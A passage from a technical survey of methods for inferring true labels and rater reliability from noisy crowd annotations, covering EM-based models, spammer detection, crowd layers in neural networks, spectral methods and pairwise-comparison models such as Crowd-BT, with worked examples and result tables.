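where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. The direction of wⱼ shows which features the rater relies on, and its length shows how consistently. A high threshold τⱼ describes a rater who is reluctant to say "yes".

Suppose one rater judges only by the first feature, with w = (2, 0), and another only by the second, with w = (0, 2), and both have a threshold of zero. On an item with x = (1, −0.5), the first answers "yes" with probability 0.98 and the second with probability 0.16. Both are competent, but they will disagree on most items like this one. Welinder and colleagues fit the model by alternately improving the raters' parameters with the items fixed and the items' vectors with the raters fixed.

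Their main example used 240 photographs: 50 each of two species of duck, 50 of Canada geese, 50 of grebes and 40 with no clearly visible bird. Forty Mechanical Turk workers per photograph said whether they could see a duck. The workers' fitted vectors fell roughly into three groups. Workers in the first group picked out the ducks, those in the second also accepted grebes, and those in the third accepted ducks, grebes and geese. The model labelled 75.4% of the photographs correctly, against 68.3% for majority voting and 60.4% for GLAD. Only 100 of the photographs showed ducks, so answering "no" every time would have scored 58.3%.

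GLAD did worse than majority voting here because raters who mistake grebes for ducks do so on the same pictures, which violates the conditional independence that GLAD assumes. Welinder's model assumes independence only after conditioning on the item's whole vector, so it can attribute the shared errors to a grebe's resemblance to a duck. In a separate simulation, Welinder and colleagues found that GLAD also did worse than majority voting when raters' thresholds varied widely.

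The richer description needs more data because, with two features, the model must estimate two numbers for each image and three for each rater. Forty labels per image can be enough to estimate them, but two or three labels are too few.

### Learning a classifier at the same time

All the models so far use only the labels. But items usually have measurable features, such as the size and shape of a suspicious region on an X-ray, and people often collect labels to train a classifier on these features. Raykar and colleagues estimate the classifier, the true answers and the raters' error rates together.

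In Dawid and Skene's model, each item starts with the same class probabilities, the overall frequencies. Raykar and colleagues replace them with a prediction for the particular item. If fᵢ is the list of its features and w a list of weights, the classifier puts the probability of "malignant" at pᵢ = σ(w · fᵢ). Let Aᵢ be the probability of the labels that item i received if it is malignant, and Bᵢ their probability if it is benign, both calculated from the raters' sensitivities sⱼ and specificities tⱼ. The E-step is then

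μᵢ = Aᵢ pᵢ / (Aᵢ pᵢ + Bᵢ (1 − pᵢ)),

where μᵢ is the new probability that item i is malignant. The M-step re-estimates each rater by fractional counting, as before. It also retrains the classifier with the μᵢ as its target labels. A classifier that accepts only definite labels can learn from μᵢ = 0.8 if it receives eight copies of the item marked "malignant" and two marked "benign".

In logarithms, with yᵢⱼ = 1 for a "malignant" label and 0 for a "benign" one, the E-step becomes

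log( μᵢ / (1 − μᵢ) ) = w · fᵢ + c + Σⱼ yᵢⱼ [ log( sⱼ / (1 − sⱼ) ) + log( tⱼ / (1 − tⱼ) ) ],

where c is the same for every item if all raters label everything. The classifier's term sits beside the raters' terms, as if it were one more rater who happens to have seen every item.

Raykar and colleagues tested the method on 2,115 regions from mammograms, 497 of them malignant, whose true labels were known from biopsies. They simulated two expert radiologists and three novices. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen malignant region scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. A classifier trained by the joint method reached an AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.882 when trained on majority-vote labels and 0.915 when trained on the biopsy results. The joint method's estimates of the true labels reached 0.991, compared with 0.962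 for majority vote. With one expert and seven novices, the gap was wider, at 0.967 compared with 0.872.

Estimating the labels first and then training the classifier gave a lower AUC than doing both together, 0.884 instead of 0.905 for the classifier and 0.921 instead of 0.972 for the labels.

These radiologists' ratings were simulated with coin flips, so the model's assumptions held exactly. Raykar and colleagues also tested the joint method on 75 breast lesions that four real radiologists had rated. It raised the classifier's AUC from 0.828 to 0.879, but raised the AUC of the estimated labels only from 0.937 to 0.944.

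The classifier can reinforce mistakes that most raters share. If most radiologists overlook small tumours, it will learn that small regions are benign, and its predictions will then count as further evidence for the wrong label. The model cannot detect this because it keeps Dawid and Skene's assumption that errors depend only on the true class.

### Finding the random answerers

An organiser who pays by the task also wants to know which raters are worth paying. Raykar and Yu define a spammer as a rater whose answers do not depend on the truth. Such a rater says "yes" equally often when the truth is "yes" and when it is "no", so s = 1 − t. Their score measures the distance from that condition:

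S = (s + t − 1)².

A perfect rater scores 1 and a coin-flipper scores 0. So does someone who answers "yes" every time. A rater with s = t = 0.9 and one with s = t = 0.1 both score 0.64, since reversed answers are just as informative. For K classes, the score compares every pair of rows in the confusion matrix:

S = [1 / (K(K − 1))] Σ over pairs of rows c and d, Σₖ (θ(c, k) − θ(d, k))².

If all rows are equal, S is zero.

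Raykar and Yu then built the score into EM. Their algorithm, SpEM, gives each rater a prior proportional to exp(−λⱼ(sⱼ + tⱼ − 1)²/2), which pulls the estimates towards those of a spammer. SpEM estimates the strength λⱼ separately for each rater from the data. λⱼ shrinks for raters whose answers are informative and grows for the others, and SpEM drops any rater whose λⱼ passes a threshold. In a simulation with five good raters and up to 100 spammers, SpEM detected almost 90% of the spammers, compared with about 40% for ordinary EM followed by a cut-off on s + t − 1.

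On real data, removing spammers hardly changed the final answers. SpEM dropped 12 of the 164 workers in the sentence task, and its accuracy was 93%, the same as EM's and one point above majority voting. In a task where workers had to tell two kinds of blue bird apart, it dropped 11 of 39 workers and scored 91%, against 90% for EM and 76% for majority voting. EM already gives a spammer's vote a weight close to zero, so removing spammers mainly saves their wages.

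A rater's score is also uncertain when they have labelled only a few items. Raykar and Yu therefore rank raters by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the score. This protects the organiser from lucky spammers, but it also places honest newcomers near the bottom.

### Crowd layers in neural networks

Raykar's method extends to neural networks, but each M-step then requires training a network. Rodrigues and Pereira (2017), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, found that one round of EM per pass through the data usually worked, though the best schedule varied between data sets. They proposed a simpler method, the crowd layer, which does not use EM.

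The network first turns an item into a list p of K class probabilities. For each rater j, the crowd layer multiplies this list by a K × K matrix Wⱼ and turns the result into a prediction of what that rater will say:

P(rater j says l) = exp( (Wⱼp)ₗ ) / Σₘ exp( (Wⱼp)ₘ ).

Training adjusts the network and all the matrices together to make the raters' labels more probable. A rater who skipped an item has no effect on that item. If a rater often calls a street a highway, Wⱼ comes to link the two classes, and the rater's "highway" labels then push the network away from "street" less strongly. After training, the developer removes the crowd layer and keeps the network.

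The entries of Wⱼ are not probabilities, although Rodrigues and Pereira found that the fitted matrices resembled the raters' true confusion matrices. The formula does not force p to represent the truth, because the network could scramble the classes and the matrices could reverse the scrambling. Rodrigues and Pereira guard against this by starting every Wⱼ as the identity matrix, which assumes that each rater's most likely answer is the true class. They report that the problem appeared when they added more parameters per rater.

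They compared the methods on two image tasks. In one, five simulated raters labelled images of cats and dogs; one rater guessed at random and another labelled most cats as dogs. In the other, Mechanical Turk workers sorted 1,000 photographs from the LabelMe collection into eight kinds of scene. Each photograph had about 2.5 labels, and the workers were right 69% of the time on average. The figures give the percentage of new images that the trained network classified correctly, averaged over 30 runs.

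| How the network was trained | Cats and dogs | LabelMe scenes |
|---|---|---|
| On majority votes | 71.4 | 76.7 |
| On Dawid and Skene's estimates | 76.8 | 80.8 |
| Jointly with confusion matrices, by EM | 80.2 | 82.7 |
| With a crowd layer | 80.3 | 83.2 |
| On the true labels | 84.9 | 90.0 |

Joint training clearly helps. The crowd layer leads EM by at most half a point, and each figure has a spread of about one point, so the layer's advantage is mainly convenience. The gap to the true labels remains large on the scenes, where real people made the errors.

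The crowd layer was introduced without a proof that it finds the right answer. In *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels*, Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023) gave a proof for a version whose matrices are true confusion matrices. Under their conditions, training recovers both the raters' error rates and the correct classifier, even when there are a limited number of items and each rater has labelled only some of them. The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) adds that this version does not require conditional independence, because its training objective scores each rater's label separately instead of multiplying the raters' probabilities together. This version still gives each rater the same error rates for all items of a class, so raters who systematically miss small tumours remain a problem.

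*Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (2019) also aims to keep the network from learning the raters' errors. It penalises the sum of the confusion matrices' diagonal entries, which are the raters' estimated accuracies. This favours solutions in which the raters are noisy and the network's own output is clean.

### One label per item

With a fixed number of labels, having a second rater label an item means labeling one fewer new item. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, asked whether raters need to label any of the same items. Dawid and Skene's method requires this overlap. With one label per item, the majority vote is that label, so the first M-step estimates that every rater is perfect and EM stops there.

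Khetan and colleagues let a classifier take the place of the second rater. Their algorithm, model-bootstrapped EM, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the raw labels, errors included.
2. Let it predict the class of every training item.
3. Treat the predictions as the truth and estimate each rater's confusion matrix by counting.
4. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each class for each item, given its label and the matrix of the rater who gave it.
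5. Retrain the classifier, weighting each possible class by its probability.

Two rounds were enough in Khetan and colleagues' experiments. One experiment used 50,000 small photographs in ten classes and 100 simulated raters, of whom a fifth were always right and the rest chose at random. With one label per photograph, each rater labels about 500. If the first classifier is right only half the time, a perfect rater will agree with it on about 250 photographs and a random one on about 50, so the two kinds are easy to tell apart. In step 4, a random rater's label then gives all ten classes the same probability and stops influencing the classifier. The trained network performed almost as well as one given the raters' true matrices.

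The method depends on the first classifier not memorising the wrong labels. A network flexible enough to reproduce every label would agree with every rater, so the method would again estimate that they are all perfectly reliable.

Khetan and colleagues also worked out when single labels are the better use of a fixed budget. For yes-or-no questions and equally good raters, with N labels in all and r labels per item, their bound on the classifier's extra error is proportional to

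√(r / N) / (1 − 2b),

where b is the average probability that step 4 assigns to the wrong answer. More labels per item reduce b, but they leave fewer items to learn from. If raters are right 82.5% of the time, the factor √r / (1 − 2b) is about 2.37 for one label per item and 2.38 for three, so the two plans are level. Above that accuracy, single labels win. At 70% the factors are 6.3 and 4.7, which favours three labels. This is only an upper limit on the error, however, and in the experiments single labels were best at much lower accuracies.

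The result also held for real workers, who had marked which of 80 kinds of object appeared in photographs from the MS-COCO collection. With a budget of 35,000 labels, labeling 35,000 photographs once each worked better than labeling fewer photographs several times. When all the photographs had about nine labels each, the new method had only a small advantage over EM and majority voting. Its F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms, was 0.451, compared with 0.447 for EM, 0.433 for majority voting and 0.512 for training on the final reference labels.

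The advice assumes that new items are very easy to obtain. That is true of photographs from the internet, but a hospital that has labeled all 75 of its lesions has no more to label, so another radiologist can only give second opinions on the same lesions.

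## 2011 to 2017: what agreement alone can reveal

For decades, EM had no guarantee about the quality of its estimates. From 2011, researchers worked out what they could learn about raters from agreement alone, how many labels this takes, and which assumptions it requires.

### Three raters and three agreement rates

Suppose three one-coin raters, A, B and C, answer the same yes-or-no questions and err independently. Suppose also that the true answer is "yes" for half the questions. A and B agree on 74% of the questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. These three figures are almost enough to work out each rater's accuracy.

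Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are pᵢ and pⱼ, this happens with probability

pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ).

Let aᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1 be a rater's edge over guessing. It is 1 for a perfect rater, 0 for a guesser and −1 for someone who is always wrong. In terms of edges, the probability of agreement is (1 + aᵢaⱼ)/2, so

aᵢaⱼ = 2 × (agreement rate) − 1.

The product of the edges is therefore 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of A's edge, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. A's edge is then 0.8, which makes B's 0.6 and C's 0.4. Their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%.

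Two raters would not have been enough, because they give only one agreement rate for two unknown accuracies. Four raters give six agreement rates for four unknown accuracies, so the two extra rates can show that the model doesn't fit.

The calculation is sensitive to chance when there are few questions. With 100 questions, the 62% figure has a standard error of almost 5 points. If B and C happened to agree on only 57 questions, the same steps would give A an accuracy of 102%. The trouble comes from dividing by a small number. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, reduce it by choosing, for each rater, the two other raters whose agreement with each other is furthest from chance. They also extend the calculation to K possible answers. For each pair they compute

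Nᵢⱼ = ((K − 1)/K) × (agreement rate − 1/K),

which equals (pᵢ − 1/K)(pⱼ − 1/K) in the one-coin model, and then solve for the accuracies as above.

### The label-swap ambiguity

0.64 also has a negative square root, −0.8. With that root, the edges would be −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, and the accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. These raters would agree with each other exactly as often as the first three.

More data cannot show which solution is correct, because reversing every true answer and replacing each accuracy p with 1 − p leaves the probability of every possible set of votes unchanged. In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) therefore assume that the raters' average accuracy is above 50%. This selects the first solution, with an average of 80%, over its mirror image, with an average of 20%.

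Individual raters can still be worse than chance. If C were right only 30% of the time, C would agree with A on 34% of questions and with B on 38%. The two possible solutions for the accuracies of A, B and C would be 90%, 80% and 30%, or 10%, 20% and 70%. Only the first has an average above 50%, which would show that C is usually wrong.

Karger and colleagues also suggest defining the right answer as whatever most of the crowd would say. This definition makes raters right more often than not, but the method then measures the crowd's opinion, which may be false.

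### The spectral meta-learner

With many raters, each trio gives a slightly different estimate. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) uses all pairs of raters at once. Its method, the spectral meta-learner, also allows each rater a separate sensitivity sᵢ and specificity tᵢ. The rater's edge becomes aᵢ = sᵢ + tᵢ − 1, and its square is Raykar and Yu's spammer score.

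The method counts each "yes" as +1 and each "no" as −1, and computes the covariance of every pair of raters, which measures how far their votes rise and fall together. Let Y be the true answer, also +1 or −1, and let b be the share of items whose answer is "yes" minus the share whose answer is "no". Given the truth, rater i's average vote is a constant plus aᵢY. Since the raters err independently, their votes move together only because both follow Y. The variance of Y is 1 − b², so the covariance of raters i and j is

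qᵢⱼ = (1 − b²) aᵢaⱼ.

For A, B and C, b is zero and the products are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Every row is a multiple of every other row, so the matrix has rank one. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that comes out multiplied by a constant when the matrix is applied to it. Applying this matrix to the list of edges (0.8, 0.6, 0.4) gives the same list times 1.16. For any eigenvector that isn't a multiple of this list, the constant is zero. The leading eigenvector is therefore proportional to the edges, and sorting its entries ranks the raters.

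Each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix is the variance of one rater's votes, which here is 1 for everyone. Parisi and colleagues replace these entries with values that fit the rest of the matrix. They choose numbers uᵢ so that uᵢ + uⱼ is as close as possible to log |qᵢⱼ| for every pair of raters, then put exp(2uᵢ) on the diagonal.

The eigenvector ranks the raters but does not give their accuracies, because the factor 1 − b² is unknown. The eigenvector's sign is also arbitrary, which is the label-swap ambiguity again. Parisi and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by assuming that most raters are better than chance.

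To label an item, the spectral meta-learner weights each vote by the rater's entry in the eigenvector. For one-coin raters, the ideal weight is log(p/(1 − p)), which is close to 2a when the edge a is small, so the eigenvector's weights work well for mediocre raters but are too low for outstanding ones. With these weights, five raters with accuracy 0.6 can outvote one with accuracy 0.9, while log-odds weights would require six. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do poorly when one rater is far better than the rest.

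In their simulations, 100 raters answered 600 questions, and the average of each rater's sensitivity and specificity was between 0.3 and 0.8. The most accurate rater had the largest eigenvector entry in at least 80% of runs and ranked among the top five in more than 99%. When a third of the raters pursued their own set of answers, a second eigenvector appeared, which is a sign that the model fits poorly. In that case, EM sometimes reached a poor solution if it started from the majority vote, but this was much less likely if it started from the spectral labels.

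Parisi and colleagues also tested the method on 17 real data sets, with 33 machine-learning programs as the raters. The starting point made little difference when the programs erred almost independently, but the spectral start sometimes avoided a bad result when many programs were barely better than chance. The spectral start's median accuracy was never below that of the majority start. Researchers later used the same eigenvector to weight the teachers who train agents.

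### How many labels each item needs

Karger and colleagues asked how many labels an organiser must buy to reach a given error rate. They summarise the quality of a crowd by q, the average of (2p − 1)² across raters, where p is the probability that a rater labels an item correctly. If a tenth of the raters are perfect and the rest guess, q is 0.1.

To bring the share of wrong answers down to ε, their method needs a number of labels per item proportional to

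(1/q) log(1/ε).

No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor for every crowd of quality q. Majority voting can need a number proportional to (1/q²) log(1/ε).

The difference can be explained with a crowd in which a fraction q of the raters are perfect and the rest guess. With ℓ labels on an item, the perfect raters cast about qℓ correct votes, while the guessers' votes typically favor one answer or the other by about √ℓ. A simple majority is therefore reliably right only once ℓ is well above 1/q², which is 100 when q is 0.1. If we knew who was guessing, we would need only one perfect rater per item, and about 1/q labels, or ten, would usually include one.

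The algorithm finds the better raters by passing scores back and forth:

1. Give every rater a random starting weight that is positive on average.
2. Score each item by adding up the weighted votes of its raters.
3. Give each rater a new weight, which is higher if the rater's votes match the items' scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then take a weighted vote.

When the algorithm updates a rater's weight, it leaves that rater's votes out of the items' scores, so no rater can confirm their own answers. Repeating these steps amounts to computing a leading eigenvector, much as in the spectral meta-learner.

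The proof requires one-coin raters, yes-or-no questions of equal difficulty and an average accuracy above 50%. It also requires the organiser to assign items at random, with the same number of labels per item and the same number of items per rater. There must be very many items, and each rater must answer at least about 1 + 1/q of them.

The constants in the guarantee are also large. For q = 0.3 and an error rate of 1%, it requires 565 labels per item. In a crowd of perfect raters and guessers, even someone who knew which raters were guessing would need 11, because with fewer labels too many items would reach only guessers. The proof therefore shows how the number of labels needed grows as the crowd gets worse, but it is a poor guide to how many to buy.

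A more practical result concerns when the method is worth using at all. If each item receives ℓ labels and each rater labels r items, the method beats majority voting only when

(ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1.

Below this threshold, more rounds make the answers worse. Karger and colleagues saw similar behaviour in other methods, including EM. They tested the prediction with 28 Mechanical Turk workers who compared colours in 50 questions. The estimated q was 0.175, which puts the threshold at about five labels per question, but the method began to beat majority voting at about eight.

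Karger and colleagues also proved that choosing questions as the answers arrive reduces the number of answers needed by at most a constant factor in the worst case. The proof assumes that workers are anonymous and do not return. An organiser who can recognise good workers and rehire them may need far fewer answers.

### A better starting point for EM

Zhang and colleagues proved guarantees for estimating Dawid and Skene's full confusion matrices. Agreement between pairs of raters does not determine these matrices, so the method also uses agreement among three. It divides the raters into three groups and averages the votes within each. These averages behave like the votes of three raters, and the method estimates each group's average confusion matrix from how often each combination of answers occurs. It then estimates each rater's own matrix by comparing that rater's answers with those of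 another group.

The classes come out in no particular order, which is the label-swap ambiguity for K classes. Zhang and colleagues order them by assuming that, on average within each group of raters, the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. This assumption can hold even if a group includes a few bad raters.

EM then starts from these matrices. With enough raters and items, a single round labels every item correctly with high probability, and the estimated matrices are about as accurate as any method could make them. This requires, among other things, that every class occurs, that the groups' answers distinguish all the classes, and that no entry in a rater's matrix is zero or too close to zero. An organiser can meet the last condition by replacing a few labels with random ones.

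The number of items that the proof requires grows with the thirteenth power of 1/σ, where σ measures how clearly the groups' answers distinguish the classes, so halving σ multiplies the requirement by 8,192. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright, 2016) gives an example in which the proof requires at least n¹⁴ items for n raters, or a hundred trillion for ten raters. Majority voting would very probably label every item in that example correctly.

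### Assuming only an order

Shah and colleagues also object to the assumption that a rater is equally accurate on every question. Their permutation-based model gives each rater a separate accuracy on each question, subject to only two constraints. A better rater must be at least as likely as a worse one to be right on every question, and every rater must be at least as likely to be right on an easier question as on a harder one. For example, one rater could be right 99%, 95% and 60% of the time on three increasingly hard questions, and another 98%, 70% and 55%, without any formula connecting these numbers.

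GLAD is a special case of this model when no rater has negative expertise. The model does not fit Welinder's bird-watchers, because a rater who judges by beaks and one who judges by plumage can each be more accurate on different pictures. It also assumes that no rater is worse than chance on any question, which removes the label-swap ambiguity. Shah and colleagues defend this assumption by citing evidence that crowd workers at worst answer at random.

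Some questions may be too hard for everyone, so Shah and colleagues weight each mistake by the raters' average squared edge over guessing on that question. Mistakes on questions where everyone guesses therefore have zero weight. With L labels per question on average, the best possible worst-case error under this measure is proportional to 1/L, apart from logarithmic factors. The best possible rate is also 1/L when each rater has a single accuracy, so letting accuracy vary by question slows the rate by at most logarithmic factors.

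Nobody knows a fast way to compute the estimate that achieves this rate. Shah and colleagues offer a faster method called OBI-WAN. It splits the questions into two halves, ranks the raters by the leading eigenvector on one half, and takes an unweighted majority vote among the top raters on the other. It then swaps the halves and repeats. To choose how many top raters to include, it checks how many questions then have a clear majority. For the full permutation-based model, OBI-WAN's guaranteed error falls only as 1/√L, so halving the error bound takes four times as many labels instead of twice as many. OBI-WAN achieves the faster rate when each question has a single difficulty number that moves all raters' accuracies towards 50%.

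In one of their simulations, about √n of the n raters were right 90% of the time and the others guessed. OBI-WAN made far fewer errors than EM with Zhang's spectral initialization, even though Dawid and Skene's assumptions held exactly.

### Gains over majority voting on real data

Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on five sets of crowd labels. The table gives the percentage of items that each method labelled wrongly.

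| Task | Majority vote | EM from majority vote | EM from spectral start | Karger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 24.1 | 11.1 | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| Sentence pairs | 10.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 39.8 |
| Document quality | 34.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 52.0 |
| Dog breeds | 19.6 | 16.7 | 16.9 | 31.7 |
| Web search results | 26.9 | 15.7 | 15.9 | 42.9 |

EM clearly beat majority voting on all five datasets. Spectral initialization made almost no difference to accuracy, and its one-point lead on the bird dataset is about one photograph out of 108. The main benefits of spectral initialization are the guarantee and, in simulations, faster convergence.

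Karger and colleagues' method did much worse than majority voting on four of the five tasks. On document quality, a yes-or-no task, it was wrong more than half the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its idealised assumptions fail on real data. For example, it assumes equal workloads, but workloads in the sentence task were far from equal.

Even on the same data, EM's measured gain over majority voting varied between studies. On the sentence pairs, Zhang and colleagues found a gain of three points, while Raykar and Yu had found one point.

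In *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (2017), Zheng, Li and colleagues compared 17 methods on five other data sets and found that none was consistently the best. The table shows four of the methods on the four sets with fixed answer options. The first row gives the F1 score for finding matching products, because answering "different" every time would be right on almost nine pairs in ten. The other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

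| Task | Labels per item | Majority vote | EM, one accuracy per rater | GLAD | Dawid and Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two products the same? (F1) | 3 | 59.1 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 71.6 |
| Is a tweet positive about a company? | 20 | 93.3 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 96.0 |
| How relevant is a document? | 4.9 | 54.2 | 48.2 | 53.6 | 61.3 |
| How adult is a website's content? | 8.4 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.5 | 36.0 |

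Dawid and Skene's original method gained most on the product task. One difference is enough to show that two products are not the same, but confirming a match means checking every feature. Workers were therefore much more accurate on pairs that differed than on pairs that matched, and a single accuracy figure per worker cannot represent that gap.

On document relevance, EM with a single accuracy per worker did six points worse than majority voting, partly because of its starting point. When Zheng and colleagues started it from each worker's simulated score on 20 test questions, its accuracy rose seven points to 55.2%. EM with a full confusion matrix per worker did better still. It had an average of about 129 answers per worker to estimate each matrix from, although most workers gave far fewer.

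Modelling difficulty was not worth the extra computation on these data. GLAD never beat majority voting by more than two points, and on document relevance it took 97 minutes, compared with 11 seconds for Dawid and Skene's method. Li and Yu report that a simple weighted vote, repeated with updated weights, matches the leading methods and runs about a hundred times faster.

In the fifth data set, workers rated the strength of an emotion in a text from −100 to 100. The simple mean of their ratings was off by 12.0 points on average. All three methods that estimated the workers' reliability did worse, with average errors between 12.2 and 16.4 points.

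Test questions helped little when each item already had many labels. In the tweet task, every worker had first answered 20 questions with known answers. Starting Dawid and Skene's method from the workers' scores on those questions changed its accuracy from 96.0% to 95.9%.

On the adult-content task, no method labeled more than 36.5% of the websites correctly. The average worker was right 65% of the time, so a majority of about eight independent workers should have been right much more often. Either the workers who gave most of the answers were much less accurate than average, or many workers made the same mistakes. Simulated scores on 20 test questions per worker raised the accuracy of Dawid and Skene's method only to 36.9%.

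## 2013 to 2026: from labels to pairwise comparisons

Crowd workers can compare items as well as label them. In *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) used comparisons to rank texts by reading difficulty, on a scale of 12 American school grades. They expected comparisons to be faster than grading and less prone to error. A rater who cannot tell whether a text suits grade 7 or grade 8 can often still say which of two texts is harder.

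Dawid and Skene's model could treat each pair as an item with two possible answers, but it would ignore how far apart the two options are. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater's chance of choosing the better option rises with the difference in scores, so the raters' errors help estimate that difference. If raters with a coefficient of 1 split 60 to 40 on a pair, the scores differ by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If they split 95 to 5, the scores differ by 2.94. Dawid and Skene's model would attribute the 60 to 40 split to worse raters.

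Taking a majority vote on each pair discards this information. When Chen and colleagues took a majority vote before fitting the Bradley–Terry model, the ranking ordered 67.0% of text pairs correctly at best, compared with 68.2% when the model used every answer.

### Flipped answers and scaled differences

The plain Bradley–Terry model treats all raters alike. Chen and colleagues' model, Crowd-BT, gives rater k a probability ηₖ of reporting the preference that the Bradley–Terry model generates. Otherwise, the rater reports the opposite. With Δ = rᵢ − rⱼ for the score difference,

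P(rater k prefers i to j) = ηₖ σ(Δ) + (1 − ηₖ) σ(−Δ).

A rater with η = 1 follows the plain model, one with η = 0.5 answers at random, and one with η = 0 reverses every preference.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, instead multiply the score difference by a coefficient for each rater. They start from a 1927 model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which a rater forms a noisy impression of each option and picks the one that seems better. Jin and colleagues divide the noise by βₖ, so the impression of option i is rᵢ + εᵢ/βₖ. If the noise ε follows a Gumbel distribution, the result is

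P(rater k prefers i to j) = σ(βₖΔ),

the Bradley–Terry model with a rationality coefficient. Normally distributed noise gives Φ(βₖΔ/√2), which is nearly the same curve. This approach also covers rankings of three or more options, because a rater can sort any number of impressions. Crowd-BT has no such natural extension.

The table shows how often two imperfect raters choose the better option under the two models.

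| Score difference | Flipped answers, η = 0.8 | Scaled difference, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 63.9% | 62.2% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| 10 | 80.0% | 99.3% |

The two raters are hard to tell apart until the difference Δ is well above 2. For small differences, the first formula is close to ½ + (2η − 1)Δ/4 and the second to ½ + βΔ/4, so the first rater's edge over guessing, 2η − 1, has the same effect as β. On obvious pairs, the first rater still errs 20% of the time, while the second rater's error rate falls towards zero.

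Flipping therefore suits errors unrelated to the options, such as pressing the wrong button or, when η is near zero, reading the scale backwards. Scaling suits raters with weak discernment, who may easily tell a picture book from a legal contract but not a grade 7 text from a grade 8 one.

The choice of model also determines how much one careless click can distort the estimates. When the scores differ by 10, the first model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.20 and the second gives it 0.007. Fitting a few such clicks with the second model therefore requires lowering the rater's coefficient on all pairs or moving the scores closer together.

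*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a rater who makes an informed judgement with probability q. If the rater guesses the rest of the time, the model is Crowd-BT with η = (1 + q)/2. Since q cannot be negative, η cannot fall below 0.5, so the model cannot represent reversed raters.

Gupta and Narayanan (2018), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, assume that each pair has one true order, shared by all raters, which each rater flips with some probability. Two raters who never flip therefore agree on every pair, whereas in Crowd-BT they can disagree on a close pair because the Bradley–Terry model generates a new preference for each answer. Much as in Raykar's method for labels, a classifier predicts the true order from the items' features, and EM jointly estimates the classifier and each rater's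 flip probability. They also extend the model to let the flip probability vary from pair to pair.

### What the comparisons cannot determine

With scaled differences, the data determine only the products βₖ(rᵢ − rⱼ), so they cannot fix the scale of the scores and coefficients. They cannot fix the overall sign either, because flipping the sign of every score and every coefficient leaves the products unchanged, which is the same label-swap ambiguity as before.

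Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, who use this model to train agents, proved conditions under which no other ambiguity remains. Leaving aside raters who choose at random, the comparisons must connect all the items, directly or through other items. The raters must also be connected, through pairs that two raters have both judged and whose options differ in score. Any two solutions that fit equally well are then related by

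r′ = a·r + b and β′ = β/a,

where a is any number except zero and b is any number.

Without the overlap condition, each rater could have a separate scale. Suppose one rater has compared only items 1 and 2, and another only items 2 and 3. We could double the gap between items 1 and 2 and halve the first rater's coefficient without changing the model's predictions for either rater. A shared pair prevents this, but is not always necessary. If the first rater has compared items 1 and 2 as well as items 2 and 3, those answers fix the gap between items 1 and 3 on that rater's scale. A second rater who has compared only items 1 and 3 can then be placed on the same scale.

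The scale has to be set by convention, such as setting the largest coefficient or the typical size of the scores to 1. Choosing the sign requires an assumption about the raters. Jin and colleagues start every coefficient at 1, which assumes that most raters are trustworthy.

Crowd-BT fixes the scale of the scores in principle, because its curve flattens at a height that depends on η. But if all the score differences are small, the data stay below the flat part of the curve, and again determine little more than the product (2η − 1)Δ. Crowd-BT also keeps the label-swap ambiguity, since reversing the sign of every score and replacing each η with 1 − η leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

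### Crowd-BT in practice

Plain maximum likelihood can fail even when all raters are equally good. If the texts in one group won every comparison with texts in another, moving the two groups' scores further apart would always raise the likelihood, so no finite scores would maximize it. Chen and colleagues prevent this by adding an imaginary text that wins once and loses once against every real text. They then alternate between improving the scores and improving the ηₖ, starting with η = 1 for every rater.

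To test this starting point, they simulated 100 raters and drew 400 pairs from 100 items. Ten raters compared each pair. The table shows the share of item pairs that were put in the right order. In the last column, each rater's η started from that rater's score on five test questions.

| Raters' average probability of a right answer | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, all start at 1 | Crowd-BT, start from test questions |
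|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.17 | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

When the simulated raters were mostly wrong, Crowd-BT produced nearly the reverse of the true ranking, as the label-swap ambiguity predicts. Five test questions per rater were enough to correct the reversal. The raters erred equally often on close and distant pairs, which suits a model that treats errors as flipped answers.

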